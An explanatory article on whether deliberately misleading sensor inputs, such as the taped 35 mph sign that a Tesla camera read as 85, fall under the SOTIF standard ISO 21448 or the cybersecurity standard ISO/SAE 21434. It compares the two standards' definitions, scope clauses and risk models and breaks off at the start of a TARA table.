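# Do deliberately misleading sensor inputs fall under safety of the intended functionality or under cybersecurity?

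## What do the two standards cover, and how does each explain an accident?

A deliberately misleading sensor input is a physical object, light or signal that someone arranges so that a vehicle's sensors, or the software that interprets them, produce false information. Two branches of automotive engineering could plausibly deal with it. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers vehicles that behave dangerously without having a fault, and cybersecurity engineering covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. A strip of tape on a speed limit sign is a simple case where it is hard to say which branch should handle the problem.

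In February 2020 the computer security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of work, much of it on the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas. Its researchers first made stickers whose colour, size and position they had tuned to fool their own image classifier, and found that the stickers also misled the car. They then reduced the four stickers to a single piece of black electrical tape about two inches long, which extended the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. With the tape in place, the camera's top prediction for the sign was 85.

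Drivers of these cars could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the cruising speed to the limit the camera had read. When a tester did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the tester braked well before it got there. The headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* slightly overstates what happened on the road. Fortune (2020) reported no injuries, and McAfee did not regard the issue as a serious risk to motorists. The tape did not seem to fool a newer Mobileye camera, though McAfee tested that camera very little. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced any plan to change the cameras already on the road.

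The case is useful because little went wrong inside the car. Nobody altered its software or sent a message over its network, and no component failed. The camera took an accurate picture of a sign with tape on it, and the cruise control adopted the speed limit it received, as Tesla designed it to.

To make sure that deliberately misleading sensor inputs never cause a crash, someone at the manufacturer has to think of the possibility during development, judge how bad it is, decide what to change, and keep watching once customers have the cars. That job could belong to the people responsible for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) or to the people responsible for cybersecurity. The two groups work from different standards, which describe the same accident in different terms.

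### Three disciplines and their standards

Functional safety, a third discipline, deals with electronics that fail or contain mistakes. Its standard is ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, and its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. Under the definitions that Koopman and Widen (2024) trace in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, behaviour is malfunctioning when it departs from the design intent, so the approach assumes that a car which does exactly what its designers intended is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, uses potholes as an example. If nobody wrote down that the car must slow for a bad surface, then driving over a pothole at speed is not a malfunction, and engineers who follow ISO 26262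 alone will build nothing to prevent it.

SOTIF fills that gap. Its standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which replaced a preliminary specification from 2019 and which ISO now lists for revision. The goal is to avoid unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance is inadequate. The standard applies where safety depends on a correct picture of the surroundings and the car derives that picture from complex sensors and algorithms. This includes emergency braking and every level of driving automation, from level 1, where the system controls either speed or steering, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without help. A cruise control that gets its speed from a camera is the sort of function the standard is meant for.

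The line between a fault and an inadequacy is partly a convention. ISO (2022) concedes that one could regard the inadequacies covered by ISO 21448 as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different remedies. Saying that the Tesla had no fault therefore means that it had no fault of the kind ISO 26262 addresses, although the car was clearly inadequate in some way.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is the standard for cybersecurity engineering. ISO wrote it jointly with SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, and it replaced a 2016 SAE guideline. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces, from first concept to decommissioning. Analysts using it work out what damage malicious adversaries could do by compromising the vehicle's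 electronics. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and the difficulty over the tape begins with that exclusion.

None of these standards is law. ISO's guidance for committees that draft standards (2019) describes them as voluntary and notes that legislation always takes precedence. They gain force when someone with authority refers to them, and this has partly happened for cybersecurity. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system and a vehicle-level risk assessment conditions of type approval, the official permission to put a vehicle model on the market. The Regulation does not require anyone to use ISO/SAE 21434, but authorities treat the standard as a good way to show compliance. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024), written for the corresponding Indian rules, offers it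 as a basis for evidence, and the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* directs manufacturers to its clause on dividing work with suppliers. Contracts then pass the duties down the supply chain. ISO describes the standard as "not legally mandatory" but increasingly a de facto requirement.

### From a condition on the road to an injury

ISO 21448 contains a cause-and-effect model, set out mostly in its definitions. The model starts with a scenario, a sequence of scenes on the road over time. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of the scenario that sets off a system reaction that contributes to dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, which is similar to the Tesla case, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.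 For the Tesla, it is the taped sign, along with any angle or lighting needed for the error to occur.

A triggering condition has an effect only when it activates a *functional insufficiency*, which ISO divides into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do, as when nobody included an uncommon road sign and the system cannot process it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. Which type the tape exposes is debatable. If Mobileye's engineers required the camera to read damaged signs and it could not, the insufficiency was in its performance; if they never considered damaged signs, it was in the specification. Both types lead to the next step, so the explanation doesn't depend on which one it was.

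When an insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the camera and its software, is activated, it produces an *output insufficiency*. In the Tesla, this was the value 85 passed to the cruise control. Some output insufficiencies are dangerous alone, but ISO has a separate term, *multiple-point functional insufficiency*, for a shortcoming in one element that is dangerous only in combination with shortcomings elsewhere. The tape seems to be such a case, because a cruise control that checked the camera against a map, or refused to raise its speed by 50 mph because of one sign, would not have acted on the misreading. One can therefore reasonably argue that the car had two insufficiencies, the second in the specification of the cruise control.

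The next step is *hazardous behaviour* by the vehicle as a whole, which here is accelerating towards 85 mph on a road where the limit is 35. Whether anyone is in danger depends on where this happens. In an example from *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), an unintended lack of braking is hazardous behaviour, and it becomes a *hazardous event* when the car is approaching a stopped vehicle and could hit it. Similarly, the acceleration caused by a taped sign is hazardous behaviour even on an empty road, and it becomes a hazardous event when the car is approaching an occupied pedestrian crossing. *Harm*, which means physical injury or damage to people, follows only if nobody regains control in time. McAfee's tester regained control by braking. ISO treats the surroundings and the failure to regain control as factors that contribute to harm, and uses the word "source" only for the hazard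 that the vehicle's own behaviour creates.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds two possible readings of "hazardous event" in ISO 21448, and a circular definition at the centre of its model. Engineers would naturally explain hazardous behaviour as the result of functional insufficiencies, but ISO defines a functional insufficiency by its contribution to hazardous behaviour. A misreading therefore counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour (or to a failure to catch misuse by the driver), and until somebody has established that, the correct term is "potential" functional insufficiency. On a car that only displays the speed limit, the same tape would cause the same camera error, but an analyst would find it much harder to connect that error to an accident.

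Czarnecki and Kuwajima set out the order in which engineers work through the clauses, which differs from the model's left-to-right order. The team first specifies the function and the conditions in which it should operate. It then identifies hazardous behaviours, such as unintended acceleration, without asking about causes, rates how severe the harm could be and how controllable the situation is, and sets criteria for acceptable risk. If severity and controllability are both above the lowest class, the team searches for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimates how likely they are to lead to the hazard. If the risk is too high, the team goes back and modifies the function. Otherwise it tests the function, decides whether to release it, and then monitors the cars in use, which can start the cycle again. The team could identify a taped sign while searching for triggering conditions,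 if someone thought of it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

That proviso is the reason for the other part of ISO's framework. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and by whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the resulting four areas with their numbers:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
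|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3, which call for different methods. Developers can evaluate a known hazardous scenario directly, for example by putting tape on a sign, driving past it and changing the software until the camera handles it. For scenarios nobody has thought of, they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when developers learn of it. Unless Mobileye had already tried taped signs on that camera, the scenario was in area 3 until McAfee told the company about it in October 2019, and it then moved to area 2 even though the cars and signs had not changed.

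Area 3 is likely to be large wherever a learned model does the perceiving. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images rather than specifying what an 8 looks like, and the network learns whatever features separate the labels. These may not be the features a person would use. Patel and colleagues list unpredictable reactions to new inputs and inconsistent treatment of similar inputs as typical weaknesses. More testing does not remove them entirely. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre. They observe that no current perception system can meet it with certainty and that intensive testing will always find violations. A learned model therefore always has some functional insufficiency that certain conditions could activate, and ordinary roads present many conditions.

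People can also go looking for those conditions. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, review ten years of methods for doing so. The best-known one calculates how the model's error would change with each pixel of an image, then shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that makes the error grow:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x)

Here x is the original image, ε is the size of the shift, and ∇x is the gradient of the error with respect to the image. The changed image x′ can look the same to a person but get a different label from the model. Researchers have produced such errors in sign recognition, vehicle detection, lidar perception and lane detection. An attacker doesn't always need access to the model. McAfee could not see inside Mobileye's software, but stickers tuned on a different classifier still worked on it. The final strip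 of tape needed less tuning, which suggests that a careless repair or graffiti could have had the same effect, though McAfee did not test this. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) finds that safety and security are more closely linked in AI systems than elsewhere, because these systems are open to their environment and process all of its inputs.

### From something worth protecting to an attack

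ISO/SAE 21434 starts with the *asset*, an object that has value or contributes to value. Each asset has one or more *cybersecurity properties* worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. A *damage scenario* is an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. A *threat scenario* is a potential cause of an asset losing one of these properties, resulting in a damage scenario. An *attack path* is a set of deliberate actions that realises the threat scenario.

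A conventional attack shows how these fit together. Suppose someone tries to make the same Tesla speed up by attacking its electronics. The asset is the message that carries the set speed to the cruise control, and the property at stake is its integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it. In the threat scenario, a forged message replaces the true one. The attack path might run through the car's mobile data connection to its internal network, where the attacker sends the forged message. The damage scenario is a crash at 85 mph.

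A *weakness* is a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. ISO/SAE's examples include a missing requirement and an outdated cryptographic algorithm. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path. In the example, an internal network that accepts messages without checking who sent them would be both.

Analysts apply these terms in a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, whose activities Breier and Hou list. Analysts identify assets and damage scenarios, then threat scenarios, and rate the impact of each damage scenario from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They look for attack paths by reasoning down from a threat scenario or, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), by starting from vulnerabilities they have already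 found. They rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. In the example matrix that accompanies the standard, an attack with severe impact and very low feasibility has a risk value of 2. ISO/SAE does not prescribe how to judge feasibility but suggests three approaches, one of which adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need.

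"Risk" therefore means different things in the two standards. In ISO 21448 it combines the severity of harm with its probability. In ISO/SAE 21434 it combines impact with how easy the attack is to carry out, and leaves out how often anyone will try. The standards also cover different kinds of loss. A stolen address book can be a serious damage scenario in ISO/SAE 21434 but cannot be a SOTIF hazard.

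### The tape in both chains

The table lists the steps of the two chains side by side and includes the taped sign wherever it clearly fits. The steps in each row correspond only loosely, because the SOTIF chain follows events in time and the cybersecurity chain follows a plan.

| Step in ISO 21448 | The taped sign | Step in ISO/SAE 21434 | The taped sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Tape on the "3", in view of the approaching camera | Attack path | Someone chooses a sign and sticks tape on it |
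| Functional insufficiency | The camera software classifies the altered 35 as 85 | Weakness | The same misclassification |
| Output insufficiency | The value 85 goes to the cruise control | Asset and cybersecurity property | No easy entry |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car accelerates towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone | Threat scenario | No easy entry |
| Hazardous event | It does so while a pedestrian is crossing ahead | Damage scenario | The car speeds up and hits the pedestrian |
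| Harm | The pedestrian suffers an injury | Impact | The safety rating for that injury |
| Risk | Probability of the harm, with its severity | Risk | Feasibility of the attack, with its impact |

The SOTIF explanation is easy to complete, but it doesn't record that a person put the tape there on purpose. The cybersecurity explanation does, but it is incomplete. Deliberate actions form an attack path only if they realise a threat scenario, and a threat scenario needs an asset that loses one of its properties, so even the attack path entry is provisional. The asset was easy to name for the forged message, but in the tape case the only object anyone tampered with is a sign, which belongs to the road authority.

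## Where do the texts themselves draw the line?

ISO 21448 does not apply to "cybersecurity threats", but neither "cybersecurity" nor "threat" is among the 34 terms it defines in clause 3. It also adopts the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, but not that of ISO/SAE 21434, which defines "threat scenario". To work out whether the exclusion covers a strip of tape on a road sign, readers have to look at how ISO arrived at the phrase and at the rest of the standard.

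### How the exclusion changed between 2019 and 2022

ISO discussed security only in the introduction to its 2019 specification. It gave data theft and loss of privacy as consequences of attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities, accepted that security risks can also make a car behave dangerously, and then wrote that "security is not addressed by this document". In the scope clause, it excluded faults under ISO 26262, harm that the technology does directly (such as eye damage from a laser) and *feature abuse*, which then meant an intentional alteration to the system's operation.

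Two years later ISO circulated a draft of the full standard, with voting open from January to April 2021. The draft kept the remark about security in the introduction and added an exclusion to the scope clause for "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities". This is the narrowest of the three wordings. It excludes an attack from SOTIF only if the attack exploits a security vulnerability of the vehicle, so a taped sign would have had a good chance of staying in scope.

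The edition ISO published at the end of June 2022 uses the shorter, vaguer phrase "cybersecurity threats" in its scope clause, and its introduction no longer contains the remark about security. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2022), the German standards institute's catalogue entry for the final draft, dates that draft to February 2022. ISO allows only editorial corrections after a final draft, so the new phrase probably entered the text between April 2021 and February 2022.

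We can only guess why the wording changed. ISO/SAE 21434 came out in August 2021, between the two editions, and the committee may have borrowed its language. Or someone may have noticed that certain attacks exploit no vulnerability in the ordinary sense and wanted those excluded too. The foreword to the 2022 edition lists four main changes since 2019, including the extension to all levels of driving automation and a new clause on monitoring cars in use. None of the four concerns security, which is some evidence against a deliberate widening. It isn't strong evidence, because the 2019 remark was already broad and the committee might have seen nothing to report.

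ISO has since registered a project for a second edition. The summary on its French catalogue page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the 2022 exclusions word for word. But the project had only just entered the work programme, and the summary seems to be copied from the current scope clause rather than to reflect a decision about the next one.

### Where the tape fits in Table 1

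The introduction to ISO 21448 includes a table that matches causes of hazardous events with the standards that deal with them. ISO groups the causes under the system itself and under external factors. Four of the external causes in the 2022 edition bear on misleading inputs, and ISO's treatment of them changed from one version to the next:

| Cause of the hazardous event | 2019 specification | 2021 draft | 2022 edition |
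|---|---|---|---|
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO 21434 or SAE J3061 | ISO/SAE 21434 or SAE J3061 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | SOTIF, ISO 26262 and European principles on displays and controls (under "system") | SOTIF (under "external factor") | SOTIF and ISO 26262, with the added words "by the user or by other road participants" |
| Vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure and weather | SOTIF and ISO 26262 | SOTIF and ISO 26262 | SOTIF, ISO 26262 and standards on electrical interference |
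| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 20077 and ISO 26262 | SOTIF, ISO 20077 and ISO 26262 | SOTIF, ISO 20077, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 |

ISO/SAE 21434 replaced SAE J3061, a guideline from 2016. ISO 20077 covers access to vehicle data from outside the car, and IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in any industry.

The tape fits most easily under the vehicle's surroundings. A painted speed limit sign is passive infrastructure because it transmits nothing. ISO's definition of a *scene*, the snapshot of the environment from which it builds scenarios, includes traffic signs by name. ISO does not specify how the surroundings must have come about, and its definition of a triggering condition does not require the condition to be accidental. People's acts can also belong to a scenario, since ISO defines an *action* as a single act by any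 actor, and an actor can be a person. However, nobody in ISO's examples is trying to cause trouble. The examples include a tree falling on the road, a traffic light turning green, and an emergency braking system mistaking a sign for a car.

The term *erroneous pattern*, from the 2019 specification, would have suited the tape even better. ISO defined it as an "input that can trigger unintended behaviour", which describes an adversarial sticker almost perfectly and, again, has no condition about intent. The 2021 draft no longer included the term. This probably matters little, because "triggering condition" covers the same cases, but engineers who wanted to argue that misleading inputs belong to SOTIF lost a useful definition.

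Deliberately misleading inputs fit less easily under misuse. The words "or by other road participants" were new in 2022. In 2019 misuse was usage "of the system by a human" in a way the manufacturer did not intend. In 2022 ISO dropped both the system and the human from the definition, so someone outside the car, such as a pedestrian, can misuse it, at least in principle. But a note to the same definition excludes deliberate alterations of the system and, in words added in 2022, use of the system "with the intention to cause harm". Even if sticking tape on a sign counts as using the car, doing it to cause a crash is therefore not misuse. The note does not exclude tape put up as a joke, so the motives of pranksters and protesters need separate treatment.

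The tape can still fall under the standard even though it is not misuse, because misuse is only one kind of triggering condition. Snow on a sign is another, and it involves no misuse.

The remaining row, on attacks, is the only one of the four that ISO assigned to a single standard in 2022. The committee assigned the other causes to several standards each, so it could have written "this document" next to ISO/SAE 21434 if it had wanted SOTIF teams to share the work on attacks. But the row's wording has stayed essentially the same since 2019, and it has always concerned attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities.

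### The common summary is too broad

People often simplify the boundary to a rule that SOTIF covers accidents and cybersecurity covers attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a typical example. It presents a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. It explains in one background sentence that SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks", so it leaves out security.

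The paper appeared in April 2022, before the final edition, so its summary must be based on an earlier version. The summary fairly paraphrases the 2019 sentence that security is not addressed, but it excludes more than the 2021 draft, which excluded only attacks on vulnerabilities, and more than Table 1 in any version. This difference matters for a pedestrian detector if someone wears a shirt with a pattern that hides them from the camera. The shirt involves no break-in and no forged message, and whether it exploits a "vehicle security vulnerability" is debatable. If the SOTIF team drops this case because of the summary, it is assuming that the cybersecurity engineers have accepted it.

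The broad version probably comes from ISO's public catalogue page, which uses the standard's scope clause as the product description. That clause excludes cybersecurity threats without elaboration, so someone who reads only the page has no reason to suspect that the introduction is more specific.

### Information from roadside equipment and other cars

A car can also get false information when no sensor misreads anything. A roadside transmitter might broadcast the wrong speed limit, or a map might be out of date. The 2019 table did not place such cases under SOTIF, and ISO assigned active infrastructure, communication between vehicles and cloud services to other standards. The 2021 draft reversed this with a note in its scope clause. Under that note, information from infrastructure, including maps, belongs in the evaluation of functional insufficiencies if it can affect safety.

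By 2022 ISO had moved the note into the introduction and changed the scope clause to include remote operation of a vehicle and communication with a back office when these can lead to safety hazards. An annex gives further guidance on messages from infrastructure and other vehicles.

None of these passages distinguishes accidental errors from deliberate deception. A SOTIF team that follows them has to ask what the car does when a message about a speed limit is wrong, and the car will do the same thing whether a clerk mistyped the limit or somebody forged the message. But a forger usually has to get past some protection, such as a check on the sender's identity, and a missing or defective check is an ordinary vulnerability. The line in Table 1 therefore works reasonably well for messages, with the wrong content under SOTIF and the break-in under cybersecurity. Tape on a sign is harder to classify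 because the car is designed to act on the signs it reads, so there is no protection to get past.

### Feature abuse and the false hand

The 2022 scope clause excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. The second exclusion might at first seem to cover the tape, since the person who applies it acts deliberately.

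The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses "a substitute hand" to fool the system that checks whether anyone is holding the steering wheel, and places it outside SOTIF. This is clearly a deliberately misleading input, because a person has arranged a physical object so that a sensor gives a false reading. The published scope clause omits the example but keeps the wording it illustrated almost unchanged, so there is little reason to think ISO changed its position.

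Still, the false hand is outside the scope because it violates the system's *intended use*. The user of a driver assistance system that needs hands on the wheel is doing what the maker told him not to do. The person who puts tape on a sign isn't using the cruise control, so he isn't violating its intended use. The exclusion also doesn't depend on deliberateness alone. A driver who deliberately cuts in front of an automated car, out of impatience or spite, is one of the "other users" in the car's surroundings, and it would be very strange if SOTIF engineers could ignore him because he acted deliberately.

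In a note in the introduction, ISO writes that foreseeable misuse excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation". This most obviously means tampering, for example with the software or the wiring. The definition of misuse supports that reading, since the parallel phrase there is "deliberate system alterations", and a sign is not part of the system. "Operation" could also mean what the system does, which the tape did alter, because the car began accelerating towards 85 mph. But even that reading would only show that the tape is not misuse.

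### An introduction against a scope clause

So far the more detailed passages favour keeping the tape in SOTIF, but most of them, including Table 1, are in the introduction, while the exclusion of cybersecurity threats is in the scope clause. ISO drafted the standard under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, its rules for the structure and wording of standards. Under those rules, an introduction gives background and may not contain requirements, while the scope clause defines the subject of the document and the limits of its applicability. If the two conflicted, the scope clause would therefore prevail, even over Table 1.

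A defender of the broad exclusion can add that ISO presents Table 1 as an overview that "illustrates" how causes map to standards, so the table need not be complete. The missing row for attacks that exploit no vulnerability may only mean that nobody thought of them.

The passages do not openly conflict. The scope clause contains an undefined phrase, and the introduction to the same document, prepared by the same committee, describes more precisely what goes to the cybersecurity standard. Using a clear phrase to interpret an unclear one nearby is ordinary practice with technical and legal texts, and it doesn't give the introduction priority over the scope clause. The definition of a triggering condition also helps, because it has no exception for hostile acts. It appears in the body of the standard, after the scope clause, and so carries more weight than any table in an introduction.

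When ISO 21448 excludes a hazard with the words "This document does not apply to", a manufacturer can claim to follow the standard without having dealt with that hazard, but its SOTIF team is still free to deal with it. The 2019 specification was even looser. ISO made only the stated objectives of each clause binding and labelled everything else informative, so a company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had met them.

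### Which reading fits best

Several readings are compatible with the words, some only just. They appear here from the worst fit to the best.

Treating the tape as feature abuse, which is outside SOTIF, works almost only for drivers who deceive their own cars. Treating it as misuse by another road participant, which is inside SOTIF, is little better, because the definition excludes cases where the person intends harm, and those are the cases most people have in mind when they worry about tape on signs.

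A more serious candidate is the broad exclusion, on which "cybersecurity threats" means any hostile act against the car, whether through the network or the camera lens. This reading applies the scope clause in full and matches how many engineers talk. The new words about intention to cause harm also suggest that the committee was trying to exclude malicious acts. But this reading makes "cyber" redundant, since a strip of tape has almost nothing to do with computing. It also requires an unstated exception for hostile people in both the row on vehicle surroundings and the definition of a triggering condition. And where ISO did want to exclude deliberate actions, it wrote a separate item for them and restricted it to violations of intended use, which would be odd if being deliberate were already enough to exclude an action.

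On another reading, the exclusion removes the attacker, the motive and the likelihood of an attempt from SOTIF, but not the functional insufficiency that an attack exploits. If a camera reads 85 when there is tape on a 35 sign, a careless repair could also expose that shortcoming, so the SOTIF team has to deal with it and can leave the vandalism to others. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) takes a similar approach to the 2019 specification. It finds the idea of a performance limitation "compatible with" studying sensor attacks, and builds on the SOTIF improvement cycle to assess which parts of a system fail, and whether the whole stays safe, when an attacker compromises some of its sensors. It also observes that specific attacks are out of scope in ISO/SAE 21434. However, the compatibility of SOTIF methods with studying attacks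 does not establish that ISO gave SOTIF teams the job. The reading also has a practical limit, because a finely tuned adversarial patch may have no accidental counterpart, and the shortcoming it exposes could then only matter because of an attacker.

The narrow exclusion fits the texts best. It takes "cybersecurity threats" in the scope clause as shorthand for the attacks in Table 1, those that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities. This reading gives the phrase a definite meaning, agrees with the wording that ISO had put to the vote a year earlier, and is consistent with the apparent meaning of the row on surroundings and the definition of a triggering condition. It places the taped sign under SOTIF, whoever applied the tape. The case for it is good but not conclusive, since it relies on an introduction and on a draft that ISO replaced. It also leaves open whether a camera's tendency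 to misread taped signs is itself a "vehicle security vulnerability", a term that ISO 21448 does not define either. If it is, the taped sign belongs in the attack row.

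## Does altering a road sign count as an attack on the vehicle under ISO/SAE 21434?

On the narrow reading of ISO 21448's exclusion, the taped speed limit sign falls under SOTIF unless the camera's tendency to misread it is a "vehicle security vulnerability". ISO/SAE 21434 defines "vulnerability" but only partly settles the question. A cybersecurity team can treat the tape as an attack without contradicting the standard if it interprets a few terms broadly, but a team that interprets them strictly can leave the tape out and still claim to follow the standard.

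### The case for calling it an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat scenario, and choosing a sign and sticking tape on it is deliberate. The standard's definitions of an attack and an attacker (a person, group or organisation) do not mention computers, networks or gaining access to anything.

The term "weakness" is just as broad. It covers any "characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour as well as any defect, so a model that works exactly as built can have one. A missing requirement also counts, which is close to what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. If Mobileye's engineers never required the camera to cope with altered signs, the safety and cybersecurity teams could record the same omission under different names. Because people can exploit this weakness with a strip of tape, it is also a vulnerability.

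The origin of the definition of "vulnerability" strengthens this argument. ISO/SAE adapted it from ISO/IEC 27000, the general vocabulary of information security, and recorded that it had deleted the phrase "of an asset or control", which had tied a vulnerability either to something worth protecting or to a safeguard. So a vulnerability in a car doesn't have to be a flaw in a safeguard, and the lack of a safeguard on a road sign is not an objection.

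Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021) class manipulated road signs as an intentional threat to AI in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They define intentional threats as those where someone exploits the technology's limitations to cause harm, and unintentional threats as side effects of well-meant use. In one of their scenarios, an attacker studies the target's camera and image classifier, experiments with patterns, and then alters a sign or road marking with stickers or projected light so that passing cars misclassify it. They accept that this kind of attack may not need access to the car's internal systems, and argue that cybersecurity should therefore extend beyond its usual concern with digital systems.

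They also ran a small experiment that shows why the extension is attractive. They trained a traffic sign detector on German road scenes and attacked it in two ways. The first attack assumed an intruder who had broken into the car and could change the camera image digitally. Slight changes across the image made the detector report more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. The second attack assumed someone who could change only the sign, and a sticker-like patch made the detector read "keep right" as "priority road". The patch was added digitally to a stored photograph, so the experiment is no evidence about real roads. But it shows that one model can be vulnerable to both attacks, and it would be odd for a security team to study the model's errors only when an intruder causes them.

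The report has limited authority on the boundary question. Hamon (2021) presented its results in a webinar of the same title in April 2021, four months before ISO published ISO/SAE 21434, and the report mentions the standard without applying its definitions. A legal notice adds that the report does not represent Commission policy. Its distinction between intentional and unintentional threats is also blurred. Dede and colleagues observe that the same technical problems underlie both, and they define an "AI incident" as any dangerous behaviour that results from an attack or from a failure in the machine-learning pipeline. On that definition, a camera misreading a muddy sign could count as a cybersecurity incident. The report is good evidence that security specialists want to work on altered signs, but much weaker evidence about where their responsibility stops.

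### The case against

ISO/SAE 21434 covers only a vehicle's own electronics and their interfaces. It describes an item as the electronic equipment and software in a vehicle that together provide a function such as braking. A road sign is not part of an item, and the tape on the sign does not touch one. The standard also excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers. If the manufacturer's own server is out of scope, a road authority's sign surely is too.

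This argument proves less than it seems to. Because the server is excluded, the team doesn't have to secure it under this standard, but the team still has to consider a malicious update from the server, because the update ends up in the car. Similarly, nobody expects a carmaker to guard road signs. The question is whether it must deal with what comes in through the camera.

A better objection comes from clause 4, under which analysts look for damage from "the compromise of cybersecurity of the vehicle E/E systems" (E/E means electrical and electronic). The tape didn't change the Tesla's electronics, and nothing needed repair after the car passed the sign. If "compromise" means getting into a system or changing it, the tape did not compromise the car's E/E systems.

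The reply is that ISO/SAE defines cybersecurity as protecting assets against threats to a vehicle's items, "their functions" and their electronic components, and the speed control function plainly went wrong. For this reply to work, the cybersecurity side has to show that the tape reached the car's electronics through an interface and harmed an asset, something of value, there.

### Is a camera's view of the road an interface?

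"Interface" is not among the 40 terms that ISO/SAE 21434 defines. In the strict engineering sense, an interface is a connection with an agreed format, such as a diagnostic port, a Bluetooth link or the cable between the camera and the cruise control. A view through a windscreen has no agreed format. But traffic signs come closer to being an interface than most of what a camera sees, such as trees and pedestrians, because governments standardise the signs' shapes, colours and symbols so that road users can decode them.

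A broader definition of an interface, as any point where the outside world affects the electronics, covers far too much on its own. It would include lenses, lidar receivers and microphones, which agrees with ISO/SAE's remark that an item "interacts with its operational environment". But it would also include the wheel sensors that register a skid after someone pours oil on a bend. That deliberate act reaches the electronics through a sensor, but nobody would call it a cyberattack.

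Oil on the road does not count as an attack on the vehicle because the sensors report the skid accurately. No information in the car becomes false, so it is hard to name an asset that has lost its integrity. The broad sense of "interface" therefore causes no problem as long as the team is strict about assets, and most of the disagreement about the tape is about the asset rather than the interface.

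### Is a correct reading an asset?

Dede and colleagues list the sign recognition algorithms, the sensors and the vehicle's functions as the assets that an altered sign affects. The algorithms and sensors are poor candidates because altering the sign doesn't change them. A function is a better candidate, although an asset has to be an object and a function is an unusual kind of object. The most convincing candidate is the speed limit value that the camera sends to the cruise control, because analysts often treat data as an asset and this value contributes to the driver's safety whenever the car acts on it.

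The property at stake would be integrity, which ISO/SAE 21434 names but does not define. If integrity means only that nobody has tampered with the data, the value kept it, because the 85 that the camera produced reached the cruise control unchanged. But ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and the value was inaccurate because the limit was 35. Borrowing that definition is reasonable, since the committee took "vulnerability" from the same vocabulary, but it is still the team's choice, and the case for calling the tape an attack depends on it more than on anything else. ISO/SAE 21434's list of cybersecurity properties is open-ended, so a team that dislikes the borrowed definition could instead add correctness as a separate property.

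This choice means that accidents and attacks can damage the same property of the same asset, which the cybersecurity side may not want. Snow or low sun can also make the value inaccurate. The only difference is that an attack is deliberate, and the SOTIF team has good reason to protect the value too.

The answer also depends on how the team describes the asset. Suppose the vandal, instead of using tape, covers the original with a convincing 85 mph sign. If the asset is "the reading of the sign", only the tape is an attack, because the camera reads the replacement sign correctly. Describing the asset as "the speed limit in force" gives a more sensible result, since both tricks are then attacks.

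### Running the tape through a TARA

After making those choices, an analyst can carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for the tape. The table fills the gaps in the earlier cybersecurity chain and marks where a definition has to be read broadly.

| Step | Entry for the taped sign | Does a definition have to stretch? |
|---|---|---|
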